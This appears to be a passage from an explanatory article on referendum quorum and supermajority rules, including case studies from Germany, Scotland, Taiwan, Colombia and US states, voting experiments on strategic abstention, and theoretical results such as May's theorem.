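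| Vote | Approval quorum | Turnout | Yes share needed at that turnout | Yes share of valid votes | Yes votes as share of electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1926 | 50% | 39% | Impossible | 96% | 36% |
| Scotland 1979 | 40% | 64% | 63% | 51.6% | 32.9% |
| Taiwan 2025 | 25% | 29.5% | 85% | 74.2% | 21.7% |
| Colombia 2016 | 13% | 37.4% | Simple majority | 49.8% | 18.3% |

All four proposals failed, the first three because of the quorum and Colombia's because No won.

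### Germany, 1926 and 1929

In June 1926 Germans voted on a proposal by the Communists and Social Democrats to expropriate the former ruling princes without compensation. About 14.5 million voted Yes and fewer than 600,000 voted No. Yes won about 96% of the valid votes, more than the 93.3% that Herrera and Mattozzi cite from an earlier book. The government treated the bill as a constitutional amendment, which required Yes votes from a majority of the electorate, or nearly 20 million.

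Very few opponents voted No in 1926, since under the approval quorum a No vote could not affect the result. With a 50% participation quorum, voting No could have hurt their side. Turnout was roughly four million short of half the electorate, so four million more No votes would have met the quorum and still left the Yes side with a large majority.

In December 1929 a nationalist bill against Germany's acceptance of war guilt and the Young Plan for reparations won about 5.8 million Yes votes, under 14% of the electorate. If people had voted the same way under a lower quorum of 25%, the expropriation of the princes would have passed and the nationalist bill would still have failed. But opponents of expropriation would probably have acted differently in 1926 if 14.5 million Yes votes had been enough, since they would have had to outvote the supporters.

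### Scotland, 1979

The Scotland Act 1978 provided for an elected Scottish assembly, subject to a referendum. George Cunningham, a Labour MP who opposed the plan, secured an amendment requiring the government to ask parliament to repeal the act if less than 40% of the electorate voted Yes. On 1 March 1979, 1,230,937 people voted Yes and 1,153,502 voted No. Yes votes came from 32.9% of the electorate, about 268,000 votes short of the 40% threshold.

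Campaigners for the assembly complained that the register included people who had died or who appeared on it twice. Such names raise an approval quorum, since every 100,000 add 40,000 to the Yes votes required. But about 670,000 of the roughly 3.7 million names would have had to be invalid for the Yes vote to reach 40%.

Unlike the Germans of 1926, Scottish opponents voted in large numbers. Even if all of them had stayed at home, the Yes votes would have fallen short of the 40% test. But nobody knew this beforehand, and if the Yes vote had met the test, No votes could have decided which side had a majority. The No votes also had a political use that the models leave out. Parliament still had to decide on repeal, and a majority of 51.6% was easier to set aside than one above 90%. After the Conservatives won the general election that May, parliament repealed the act.

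In 1997 Scots voted again, this time without a threshold. A Scottish parliament won 74.3% of the vote on a turnout of 60.4%, so Yes votes came to nearly 45% of the electorate, enough to have met the 1979 test.

### Taiwan's change of rule

Taiwan's Referendum Act of 2003 required half of all eligible voters to take part. The first six national questions, in 2004 and 2008, all won a majority of the votes cast but failed on turnout. The two questions in March 2004 were held on the same day as a presidential election in which about 80% voted. Opposition parties urged people to refuse the referendum ballots, and referendum turnout was only about 45%. Almost 40% of eligible voters voted yes on each question, far more than an approval quorum of 25% would have required.

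In December 2017 the legislature replaced the turnout rule with an approval quorum of 25% and a majority requirement. This kept the minimum Yes vote implied by the old rule, but opponents no longer had to fear that voting No would help meet the quorum. In November 2018 voters decided ten questions on the day of local elections, and seven passed. In December 2021 turnout on four questions was about 41%, and No won all of them with more than four million votes on each. Maniquet and Morelli's model predicts that opponents will vote in such numbers under an approval quorum, although the government also campaigned for a No vote.

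On 23 August 2025 Taiwan voted on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant, whose last reactor had closed in May, subject to confirmation that it was safe. About 4.34 million people voted Yes and 1.51 million voted No. The proposal needed about 5.0 million Yes votes, so it failed by about 660,000 votes despite winning 74% of the valid votes. The Venice Commission warns about this outcome. The proposal would also have failed under the old rule, because turnout was 29.5%.

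The No vote was much smaller than in 2021. Opponents may have stayed home because they expected the Yes side to miss the quorum anyway, as in an abstention equilibrium, or they may have been less interested in the question. The totals fit either explanation, but they show that an approval quorum does not guarantee a contested vote or a high turnout.

### Colombia's 13% rule

In 2016 the Colombian government held a plebiscite on its peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. Plebiscites ordinarily required more than half of the electorate to take part, but Congress passed a special law that replaced this rule with an approval quorum of 13% of the electorate, about 4.5 million Yes votes. The proposal also had to win more Yes than No votes. The 13% quorum is slightly more than the smallest Yes vote that could win at a turnout of 25%, the level Colombia requires in constitutional referendums.

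The Constitutional Court upheld the rule in judgment C-379 of July 2016. It accepted that an approval quorum, unlike a participation quorum, makes organised abstention ineffective and so encourages both supporters and opponents to vote. The level of the quorum was more contentious than its type, because critics objected that a small minority could approve such an important agreement.

In Colombia's referendum on the peace agreement with the FARC on 2 October 2016, 6,377,482 people voted Yes and 6,431,376 voted No, on a turnout of 37.4%. The Yes vote exceeded the quorum of 13% of the electorate by more than 1.8 million votes, but Yes lost by about 54,000. The ordinary turnout rule would have made the vote invalid. Under the 13% rule, the agreement would have passed if its opponents had boycotted the vote.

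## What experiments and election data show

Colombia's Constitutional Court expected an approval quorum to bring both sides of a referendum to the polls, but in some of the models described above, opponents stay home under either kind of quorum. Researchers have tested these predictions in laboratories, where they can put the same people under different rules, though only in very small electorates. They have also compared real referendums, which involve millions of voters, but their rules were not assigned at random.

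### Groups of nine

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2013), in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, had 144 students at the University of Heidelberg vote in groups of nine over 48 rounds. In each round, a computer put every student on one of two neutrally labelled teams, one representing a change and the other the status quo. Students knew their own team and the odds of being on each, but not which teams the other eight were on. The odds varied so that a group had three, four, five or six supporters of change on average.

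Each student then stated the most she would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a cost at random from the same range, and she voted and paid that cost if it was no higher than her limit, so a limit of 40 meant a 40% chance of voting. Every member of the winning team received 600 points, whether or not she had voted. Each point was worth five cents. Students earned their average from ten randomly chosen rounds plus €5, about €21 in all.

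Every group played some rounds without a quorum and some with one. Eight groups faced a participation quorum of four votes, and the other eight an approval quorum of three Yes votes. Three is the smallest majority when exactly four people vote, so the two rules are related in the same way as the 50% and 25% quorums compared in the previous section.

Turnout averaged 53.8% without a quorum, 47.0% under the approval quorum and 39.9% under the participation quorum. It was therefore above four votes out of nine (44.4%) without a quorum and below that level under the participation quorum, which is the quorum paradox. Herrera and Mattozzi derived the paradox from the behaviour of parties, but these groups had no parties, so it arose from individual choices alone.

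The fall came from opponents of change. The table shows their average chance of voting, in per cent, alongside results from a second experiment from 2019. The 2013 figures are regression estimates that leave out the first twelve rounds, when students were still learning the game.

| Expected supporters and opponents | 2013: no quorum | 2013: approval quorum | 2013: participation quorum | 2019: no quorum | 2019: approval quorum | 2019: participation quorum |
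|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 26 | 20 | 3 | 31 | 31 | 20 |
| 5 and 4 | 49 | 37 | 14 | 46 | 43 | 25 |
| 4 and 5 | 64 | 40 | 23 | 67 | 64 | 40 |
| 3 and 6 | 62 | 38 | 23 | 66 | 58 | 39 |

Supporters of change voted slightly more often under a participation quorum. Their largest increase in turnout in 2013, from 26% to 41%, came when they expected their group to have only three members. These increases made up for only part of the fall in turnout among opponents.

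A student who set her limit at zero would pay nothing to take part, so she was boycotting the vote. When opponents expected to be a clear minority, an estimated 25% boycotted without a quorum and 84% did under the participation quorum. When they expected a narrow majority, the share rose from under 1% to 61%. Under the approval quorum, it rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, depending on the expected split.

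The boycotts by opponents who expected a majority are surprising because, in the model that Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães published in 2008, a participation quorum leads opponents to abstain only if they expect to be outnumbered. But a side with a majority may not need to vote either. In a group with six expected opponents, each of the other eight students is a supporter with probability one third, so the chance that at least four are supporters is about 26%. An opponent whose whole side stayed at home would therefore win at least 74% of the time without paying to vote.

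The students did not follow the theory closely in other respects. It predicted a turnout of 76% to 85% without a quorum, but actual turnout was 54%. It also predicted that a clear minority would vote more often than the majority (88% against 70%), because each of its members has more reason to vote, to offset the group's smaller size. The minority actually voted 26% of the time and the majority 62%. Students who expected to lose abstained much more often than the model predicts, even when there was no quorum to make abstaining useful.

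The size of the difference between the approval and participation quorums was less certain. Students stayed in the same group for all 48 rounds and could influence one another, so the most cautious test treats each group as a single observation. With eight groups for each quorum, most of the differences were large but not statistically significant on that test. The journal version, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), nevertheless reports a significantly larger effect for the participation quorum.

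### Adding a reason to vote

Students in the first experiment had no reason to vote except to change the result, but many real voters go to the polls out of duty. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) added this motive in *What are the best quorum rules*. They ran a similar experiment with 216 students in 24 groups of nine and gave 25 points to anyone who voted, whatever the result. A quarter of the time, a student's cost of voting was below 25 points, so she gained by voting even if her vote made no difference.

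Under the approval quorum, opponents voted almost as often as they did without a quorum. Only the drop from 66% to 58%, when they expected a clear majority, was significant in the group-level test. Under the participation quorum, their turnout fell by 11 to 27 percentage points. The gap between the two quorums was significant in the cautious test for all four expected splits, so the second experiment supports a difference that the first had left in doubt. Only the participation quorum increased outright boycotts.

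Under the participation quorum, opponents who expected to be a clear minority set an average limit of 20 points on what they would pay to vote, although they would receive 25 for voting. Some of them must therefore have abstained when voting would have earned them more than it cost, presumably to avoid helping to meet the quorum.

The participation quorum did not always lower total turnout. When three supporters were expected, turnout (weighted by the expected size of each camp) was 39% with the quorum and 54% without it. When six were expected, it was 57% with the quorum and 54% without it, because supporters voted more often and there were few opponents to stay away.

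The 25-point payment for voting matters because an abstention equilibrium depends on every opponent expecting the rest of her side to stay at home. If a quarter of them would vote anyway, that expectation is wrong. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues calculate that only one equilibrium then remains under the approval quorum, with opponents voting at nearly their usual rate, whereas up to three remain possible under the participation quorum. This fits the results, but they ran the two versions in different sessions. The 2019 experiment also had a smaller prize for winning, 425 points instead of 600, so the payment may not explain the whole difference.

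They also used the students' choices to calculate how often the status quo would win in groups with given numbers of supporters and opponents. The next table restates their results as the chance that the larger side loses.

| Supporters and opponents in the group | No quorum | Approval quorum of 3 | Participation quorum of 4 | Status quo wins if 4 vote No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 11% | 15% | 22% | 20% |
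| 5 and 4 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 30% | 39% | 19% |
| 3 and 6 | 11% | 7% | 16% | 4% |

Even without a quorum, a majority of one loses about a third of the time because some of its members don't vote. In every row, the participation quorum makes the majority more likely to lose, and the approval quorum makes the status quo four points more likely to win. The approval quorum therefore helps a majority that opposes change and hurts one that favours it.

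The participation quorum's effect in the last row is an example of the no-show paradox. A group with only three supporters cannot reach a quorum of four unless at least one opponent votes. The six opponents would have won every time if they had all stayed home, but they lost 16% of the time because some of them voted, enough to meet the quorum but not enough to guarantee a win.

The last column concerns a rule under which four No votes defeat the proposal, however many people vote Yes. This is a rejection quorum in Laruelle and Valenciano's sense, not Slovenia's. It gives opponents a reason to vote. When opponents expected to be outnumbered five to four, 61% of them voted under the rule, compared with 46% without it. Turnout among supporters fell from 67% to 53%. As a result, five supporters lose to four opponents slightly more often than they win.

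### Raising the quorum

Both Heidelberg experiments used a single participation quorum of 44% of the group. *A referendum experiment with participation quorums* (Hizen, 2015) tested seven levels with 78 students at Hokkaido University. The students voted in six sessions of thirteen people and twenty rounds each, with a quorum of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 or 13 votes in each round. Each student had a 51% chance of joining group A rather than group B in three of the sessions, and a 60% chance in the other three.

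Winners received 200 yen and losers nothing, while an invalid vote gave everyone 100 yen. Voting was free, so a student could gain from staying away only by making the vote invalid. Since an invalid vote gave both sides the same amount, neither was defending the status quo. This makes the set-up closer to Pauly's Dutch local referendum than to an Italian repeal vote.

Turnout was high in both groups with quorums of up to 5 votes (38%). When the quorum was 7 votes (54%), group B's turnout fell from 70–90% to 10–30% in the sessions where it expected to be clearly smaller, while group A mostly kept voting. In sessions where each student had a 60% chance of being in group A, the most common pattern was to always vote as a member of A, but to vote as a member of B only when the quorum was low. Of the 38 students in those sessions whose choices fitted one of Hizen's patterns, 21 followed this one.

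When the quorum was 7 votes, group B's abstention rarely invalidated the result, because group A could usually reach the quorum alone or nearly alone. When the quorum was 9 or more, abstention usually did invalidate it. Of those 48 rounds, 41 were invalid, compared with 2 of the other 72. The smaller group won only three rounds. In each of them, group B had seven of the thirteen members but did not know it was the majority, and it lost because many of its members abstained. Hizen (2021), the journal version, describes the same main pattern.

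These experiments show that people abstain strategically when they understand the rule, know roughly how opinion divides and have something to gain. It is harder to say whether they do so in national votes. One person in a group of nine or thirteen often decides whether turnout reaches the quorum, but one voter in an electorate of a million almost never does. Hizen points out that strategic abstention on a larger scale would need strong leadership or reliable expectations about how others will behave. The students could not talk to each other, and no party campaigned or called for a boycott. The experiments therefore leave out the coordination that could make a national boycott succeed, and they cannot test the mobilisation models.

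### Turnout across countries

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães compared all the referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that were European Union members when they wrote. Abstention was more than ten percentage points higher where a participation quorum applied. Their later paper with Vanberg puts the effect at up to 14 points and finds no effect for approval quorums in the same data. A ten-point difference is enough to matter under a 50% quorum, since it would lower turnout from 55% to 45%.

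Part of that difference could have other causes. The same three researchers warn that the type of quorum may be endogenous, meaning that whatever led a country to choose its rule may also affect its turnout. Italy held repeal votes on fourteen dates in that period, on questions that citizens' groups or regional councils had put on the ballot. France and Ireland, which have no quorum, voted mostly on questions chosen by their governments or parliaments, several of which concerned European treaties. Hizen lists Romania and Slovakia among the countries with participation quorums. Turnout in ordinary elections has also tended to be lower there, as in much of post-communist Europe.

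The bias can also run the other way. A former Colombian interior minister told Rau, Sarkar and Stokes, for *Why Is Participation Low in Referendums* (2025), that the government had been "very scared" of low participation in the 2016 peace plebiscite. That fear led Congress to relax the ordinary 50% rule. If governments that expect low turnout remove or weaken the quorum, votes without a strict quorum will include some with very low turnout, and a comparison will understate the quorum's effect.

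Rau and colleagues account for national voting habits by comparing turnout in each referendum with turnout in the country's most recent national election for candidates. In 154 referendums held in 49 countries between 1961 and 2020, turnout was lower 86% of the time, by 16.2 percentage points on average. For nearly half of the questions, the shortfall was larger than the margin of the result. They found that quorum rules did not significantly predict turnout. They attribute much of the gap to parties, which put less effort into bringing out voters because they cannot win or lose office in a referendum, especially where they rely on handing out favours rather than on policies.

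This doesn't refute the European finding, because a real effect that varies a lot between votes can also produce an insignificant estimate. Rau and colleagues also focus on government-initiated referendums, because parties may not want a high turnout in citizen-initiated ones. But a governing party is most likely to use a quorum to defend its own laws in citizen-initiated votes, as in Italy, so the study's results provide the least evidence about the cases where the effect should be strongest.

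The two explanations also overlap. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, a quorum lowers turnout because one party stops campaigning, which would look to an observer like weak party effort. About 8% of voters took part in Poland's 2015 referendum, which had the same turnout rule as the 2023 one. Rau and colleagues cite a study that attributes the low turnout to weak mobilisation by the parties. The quorum may have been one reason for the parties' lack of interest, but we can't tell from a single vote.

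Referendums held on the same day as an election show deliberate abstention more clearly, because people who are merely indifferent to the referendum have often come to the polling station anyway. Among 31 such national referendums, the median gap between votes on the referendum question and votes for the highest office was 0.4 points. In seven cases it was five points or more, and in most of those a major party or coalition had called for a boycott of the question. The gap measures how many voters skipped the question, whether or not they were following such a call. A large gap is not necessarily the effect of a quorum, since a party may also call for a boycott without one to deny the vote legitimacy.

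The experiments and the European data together make it likely that participation quorums reduce turnout in real referendums, at least where parties have a reason to exploit them. The laboratory results show that a quorum can itself cause turnout to fall, which a comparison of countries cannot show. The size of the fall in a national vote remains uncertain, and Rau and colleagues' result is a reason not to apply the European figure of ten points or more elsewhere.

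### Local referendums

Comparing votes within one state or country removes many of the differences between nations. Herrera and Mattozzi report Foley's count of local property tax measures in Oregon, where about 70 of 1,117 measures failed although additional No votes would have passed them. Opponents can therefore have defeated an otherwise successful measure by staying at home in at most about 6% of the votes.

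The number of measures the quorum stopped does not show how it affected turnout, because the count includes no comparable measures without a quorum. In November 2008, Oregon voters approved Measure 56, which removed the turnout requirement for property tax votes held in May or November. Comparing turnout in May votes before and after that change would be a better test of the quorum's effect.

Until 1 July 2008, a local referendum in the Czech Republic was binding only if half of eligible voters took part. Since then, according to International IDEA's *Legal provisions for direct democracy at the local level*, 35% must take part and at least 25% of all eligible voters must support the winning answer. To split or merge municipalities, more than half of all eligible voters must vote in favour.

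The ordinary rule combines a participation quorum with an approval quorum, and the change left opponents with fewer chances to win by abstaining. In a municipality with 1,000 voters, opponents too few to outvote supporters could block a proposal under the old rule by staying at home if it had between 251 and 499 Yes votes. Under the new rule they can do so only if it has between 250 and 349, because a proposal with fewer Yes votes fails anyway and 350 or more supporters meet the turnout requirement by themselves. If strategic abstention had been common, turnout among opponents should have risen after 2008.

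Nový (2016) studied 258 Czech local referendums held between 2004 and 2014, focusing mainly on the subject of the vote. He found that referendums on unwanted facilities, such as nuclear waste sites, had higher turnout and were more likely to produce a binding result. He notes that some citizens may abstain to stop a result from becoming binding, but Czech pollsters seldom survey voters about particular local referendums, so there is little evidence of why people stayed at home.

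Average turnout appears to have varied over the decade, but Nový's data do not isolate the effect of the 2008 reform. After a 2011 law allowed municipalities to restrict or ban gambling machines, many more referendums concerned such bans, so a simple comparison of turnout before and after 2008 would mix the effect of the quorum with the effect of the change in questions. *VOX POPULI, VOX DEI*, a study of Czech local referendums from 2000 to 2020, reports that some regions held far more referendums than others because of local safety issues or nuclear power plants. Small municipalities also held them more often than large ones, though usually without a higher turnout.

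### How much is known about approval quorums

The evidence on approval quorums is thinner and less consistent. An approval quorum led many opponents to abstain in the first experiment but few in the second. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues believe that the payment for voting reconciles the laboratory results with the European data, in which approval quorums do not reduce turnout. They may be right, but national turnout figures cannot show whether opponents voted normally, because additional supporters can make up for missing opponents. In the 2013 experiment, when six supporters and three opponents were expected, opponents voted less often under the approval quorum, but enough additional supporters voted that total turnout was slightly higher (53%) than without a quorum (50%).

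Neither experiment let parties decide how much to spend on turnout, the situation in which Herrera and Mattozzi expect approval and participation quorums to have the same effect. Testing this in a laboratory would require some students to act as party leaders who pay to bring out voters, but the published designs include only voters.

Both experiments also set the approval quorum at three votes out of nine, or one third. Neither tested a 50% quorum like Lithuania's, under which a No vote cannot affect the result.

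## Supermajorities

Opponents have a reason to vote under a supermajority rule, which they lack under a 50% approval quorum. Each No vote makes a proposal less likely to pass, and offsetting it takes s/(1 − s) Yes votes, where s is the required Yes share. That is 1.22 Yes votes at 55%, 1.5 at 60%, 2 at two thirds and 3 at three quarters.

### What each vote is worth

In the running example, the proposal passes a 60% rule because 280,000 Yes votes against 170,000 No votes give a Yes share of 62.2%. If the 60,000 opponents who stayed at home also voted No, the Yes share would fall to 54.9% and the proposal would fail. Supporters would then need another 65,000 votes to reach 60%. Under a 50% participation quorum, the same 60,000 No votes would instead cause the proposal to pass, by lifting turnout above the quorum.

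When a supermajority of the votes cast is required, people who stay at home count for neither side, so opponents gain nothing from a boycott. If all opponents stayed away, a single Yes vote would be enough. The no-show paradox cannot arise under this rule for supporters or opponents.

People still have more reason to vote when they expect a close result, but a close result is now one near the threshold s instead of one half. An opposition of 42% will almost certainly lose under a simple majority but has a good chance of winning under a 60% rule. Supporters who expect 52% are in the reverse position, and some may decide that voting is pointless.

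The effect of a supermajority rule can depend on which ballots are counted. In Illinois, a constitutional amendment passes if it wins either 60% of the votes on the question or a majority of everyone who cast a ballot for any office in that election, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. The majority route treats a skipped question as a No, but it is easier than the 60% route when more than five sixths of voters answer the question. A workers' rights amendment passed by the majority route in 2022 with just under 59% of the votes on the question.

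### Why no supermajority matches a quorum

In Herrera and Mattozzi's mobilisation model, a participation quorum lets the status quo party win without spending anything. A supermajority requirement doesn't, because the reform passes if nobody votes No. Herrera and Mattozzi do not work out how parties would campaign under a supermajority, but this can be derived from their formulas. With k = s/(1 − s), the reform passes if z·p(R) ≥ k(1 − z)p(S), which has probability p(R)/(p(R) + k·p(S)). Each party again stops spending when one more unit of spending adds one unit to its expected gain, and together these two conditions imply that R equals S. Both camps therefore turn out at the same rate, and the reform passes exactly when at least a share s of the electorate favours it.

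With stakes of 4, as in the worked example, turnout is 50% under a simple majority, 49% under a 60% rule and 47% under a two-thirds rule. The reform's chance of passing falls much further, from 50% to 40% and then to one third. A supermajority makes change harder, but both sides still campaign.

Herrera and Mattozzi ask whether some supermajority would produce the same winners as a given participation quorum. For any single value of the stakes, there is one that does. When the status quo party stays out, the reform passes if z is at least q/p(R), so a supermajority of that size picks the same winner. But the reform party spends more when it has more to win, so p(R) rises with the stakes and the matching supermajority falls. The table shows this for a 40% participation quorum.

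| Value of winning (B) | Share of the electorate the reform needs under a 40% quorum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 45% |

Replacing this quorum with a 57% supermajority rule would make some low-stakes reforms easier to pass and high-stakes ones harder. When the stakes, B, are 16, no supermajority rule can match the quorum, because under the quorum the reform can pass with the support of less than half the electorate. When B is 2.5, the reform party gives up under the quorum, and the reform fails however popular it is. When B is 4, both rules produce the same winner, but turnout would be about 49% under the supermajority and 35% under the quorum.

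### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only one rule for choosing between two options meets four conditions:

- The rule gives an answer, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- It treats both options alike. If everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
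- It responds to votes. If the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins, and an option that is already ahead cannot lose by gaining a vote.

Simple majority is the only rule that meets all the conditions. A supermajority rule gives up neutrality, the equal treatment of the options. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want a reform that needs 60%, so it fails. If all 100 switched sides, 45 would want the reform and it would fail again, so the status quo wins both times. Lawmakers could restore neutrality by declaring a tie whenever neither side reaches 60%, but this would violate the last condition, that one more vote must break a tie, because a tie at 55 to 45 would remain a tie at 56 to 44. A country also needs some law while the tie stands, and that is normally the existing one.

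Like a supermajority requirement, approval and participation quorums violate neutrality. A participation quorum also violates responsiveness, because an additional No vote can make a losing proposal pass.

The theorem does not prove that a supermajority requirement is unjust. Someone who thinks a constitution deserves more protection than a proposal to change it rejects the theorem's neutrality condition, but must explain why the existing text deserves that advantage.

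### Stability and the 64% rule

The main defence of supermajorities is that they prevent majorities from repeatedly undoing each other's decisions. For example, one voter might rank three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three voters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy is in force, a majority would replace it, so the policy could keep changing indefinitely.

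In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff give conditions under which a higher threshold prevents such cycles. They treat a policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. They also assume enough consensus that the number of voters at the midpoint between any two positions is at least the average of the numbers at those positions, which rules out two opposed camps with few people between them. Under these conditions, no cycle can occur if every change needs 64% of the vote.

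The reason is that any straight cut through the average of all the ideal points leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the voters, about 63.2%, on either side. So if 64% prefer a new policy to the old one, the average point must be on their side of the cut that separates them from the other voters, and a voter located there would prefer the new policy too. This imaginary voter would therefore approve every successful change. Her preferences cannot cycle, so the changes can't either, and once her ideal policy is in force nothing can defeat it.

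The necessary threshold is lower when there are few issues. If voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, the most unequal cut through its centre puts five ninths (55.6%) of the voters on one side. If they are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, a 60% rule is enough for up to five issues.

This is a good argument for protecting a constitution, which covers many issues and which people may amend again and again, but a much weaker one for a threshold on a single question. When there is only one issue and voters prefer the policy nearest their own, the middle voter's preferred policy already survives every challenge under a simple majority. A divided electorate, like the three voters, does not meet the consensus condition. Those three could keep cycling under a two-thirds rule, because every challenger in their example gets exactly two thirds of the votes.

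Opinion may also drift back and forth across 50%. Under a simple majority, a change in support from 51% to 49% can reverse a law. If both adoption and repeal need 60%, a law adopted with 60% support can be repealed only after support falls to 40%. This rule also delays the repeal of mistakes and protects laws adopted with 51% support before the threshold existed.

### Schwartzberg's objection

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues against supermajorities in *Counting the Many* (2014). In her account, majority rule respects each citizen's judgement equally, whereas a supermajority rule gives extra weight to the judgement of people who favour the existing arrangement. She also disputes the claim that supermajorities protect vulnerable minorities. A 60% rule lets any group with more than 40% of the vote block a change, and the people most satisfied with existing law are often already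 powerful. A vulnerable group that needs the law to change needs more votes than it would under majority rule.

She accepts that constitutions need some stability, and proposes to get it by slowing majorities down, for example by requiring time for deliberation before a final majority decision. Nevada has a roughly similar rule, under which a citizens' constitutional amendment must win a simple majority at two general elections in a row. A voter identification requirement won 73% there in 2024 and 62.4% in 2026, according to unofficial figures in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* (Byrne, 2026). The amendment passed even though support fell by about eleven points, because the rule requires only that a majority last. A supermajority rule instead requires a larger majority on a single day.

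### Majorities between 50% and 60%

In May 2005 British Columbia voted on replacing its first-past-the-post elections with the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. An assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens had recommended the change. The change needed 60% of the valid votes and a majority in at least 60% of the province's 79 districts. It won a majority in 77 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the overall vote.

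The province voted again in 2009, and support fell to 39%. In 2018, when a simple majority would have been enough, 61% voted to keep the existing system. Defenders of the threshold can point out that the 2005 majority was gone within four years, although the 2009 ballot worded the question differently and both sides by then had public campaign funding. Had the change passed in 2005, voters would have used the new system in 2009 and could have judged it from experience.

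Florida's 2024 abortion amendment won about 6.07 million votes to 4.55 million. With the same number of No votes, it needed about 750,000 more Yes votes to reach the required 60%. The law it would have overturned, which banned most abortions after six weeks of pregnancy, had been in force for six months. The legislature had lowered the limit from about 24 weeks to 15 in 2022 and voted in 2023 to lower it to six, both times by an ordinary majority. The 60% rule therefore protected the most recent policy from voters, while the legislature remained free to change it.

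On the same day, a Florida amendment to legalise recreational marijuana also failed, with nearly 56% of the vote. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Trulieve, a medical marijuana company, had provided almost $145 million of the campaign's $153 million by the end of October. People who worry that money can buy a place in a constitution have reason to welcome that result, but the supermajority rule applies to every amendment, however its campaign is funded.

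Some majorities of this size have lasted. Missouri wrote a right to abortion into its constitution in 2024 with 51.6%, and Byrne reports that voters refused to repeal it two years later. South Dakota extended Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with 56% in 2022. Wetsch (2026) reports in *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* that voters there rejected a 2026 proposal to make the extension depend on federal funding. A few cases cannot show how often narrow majorities fade, but they show that a result below 60% isn't a reliable sign that a majority will fade.

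### The American votes of 2026

The legislatures of 49 American states can put constitutional amendments to the voters. Ballotpedia's *South Dakota voters to decide on 60% supermajority requirement for constitutional amendments* (2025) counts 11 of those states that require more than a simple majority to approve them. In 2026, lawmakers in other states asked voters to approve higher thresholds. Republican lawmakers told NPR (2026) that constitutions are amended too often because a simple majority makes it too easy.

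| Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri Amendment 4 (August) | Require a majority in every congressional district for citizens' constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| North Dakota Measure 1 | Require 60% for all constitutional amendments | Rejected, about 56% No |
| South Dakota Amendment L | Require 60% for all constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| Utah Amendment B | Require 60% for citizens' initiatives that create or raise taxes | Rejected, about 62% No |
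| California Proposition 43 | Require two thirds for citizens' initiatives on local special taxes | Rejected |
| Missouri Amendment 6 | Bar the legislature from requiring more than a simple majority for initiatives | Approved |

All but the first of these votes took place on 3 November. Ballotpedia's *State lawmakers enacted 37 bills on ballot measures and direct democracy* (2026) reports that Missouri's Amendment 4 failed. The unofficial shares in North Dakota and Utah come from the North Dakota Monitor's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026) and FOX 13 News' *Utah voters oppose Amendment B, while Amendment A appears to pass*.

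Missouri's Amendment 4, a territorial requirement, was by far the strictest proposal. The state has eight congressional districts, so with equal turnout in each, just over 6% of the state's voters could have blocked an amendment by winning one district. According to Ballotpedia (2025), the rule would not have applied to amendments proposed by the legislature.

South Dakota voters have refused to raise the threshold for passing ballot measures three times in eight years. They first rejected a 55% requirement in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota Constitutional Amendment X*, and then a 60% requirement for measures on taxes and spending in June 2022, with 67.4% against. Ballotpedia's *Amendment C defeated in South Dakota* (2022) notes that the 2022 rule could have applied to the Medicaid measure five months later, which won 56% and would have failed under a 60% requirement. South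 Dakota News Watch found that four of the state's 13 measures since 2020 had passed, and that the last to win more than 60% was a medical marijuana law in 2020.

In California, local special taxes, which pay for a specific service, need a two-thirds vote if local officials propose them but only a simple majority if citizens do. Proposition 43 proposed requiring two thirds in both cases. CalMatters' *Prop. 43 would make special taxes harder to pass* (2026) gives two examples of taxes that this rule would have stopped: a Los Angeles tax on expensive property sales that won 58% in 2022, and a Sonoma County sales tax for emergency services that won 62% in 2024. Jon Coupal of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which backed the measure, argued that the power to tax "should require a higher degree of consensus". Opponents called it minority rule, since a third of voters could block a tax.

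Supporters of California's Proposition 43 had contributed almost $15 million by mid-October, and opponents $6 million. The legislature had sent the measure to the ballot by votes of 35 to 1 and 68 to 2, according to the state's official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Limits Voters’ Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services* (2026). The day after the election, Ballotpedia still listed the result as too close to call, with No ahead. The Associated Press later projected the measure's defeat, according to CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*. Hwang, Yu and Kuang's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* reported the rejection as settled.

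Edwards's *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* (Ballotpedia) counts 39 state measures between 2000 and August 2026 that would have restricted citizens' initiatives or referendums. Voters approved 17 of them. All five restrictions on the November ballot, which legislatures had proposed, failed, bringing the total to 17 approved out of 44. In June 2026, though, North Dakota voters adopted a rule that a constitutional amendment may deal with only one subject.

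Voters also seem more willing to impose supermajorities on politicians than on themselves. On the same day in November, Iowa voters approved a rule requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to raise income taxes. This is only suggestive, because Iowa and Utah have different electorates, but a voter could consistently support both results, since the Iowa rule limits lawmakers and the Utah rule would have limited voters themselves.

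### Should a higher threshold have to meet itself?

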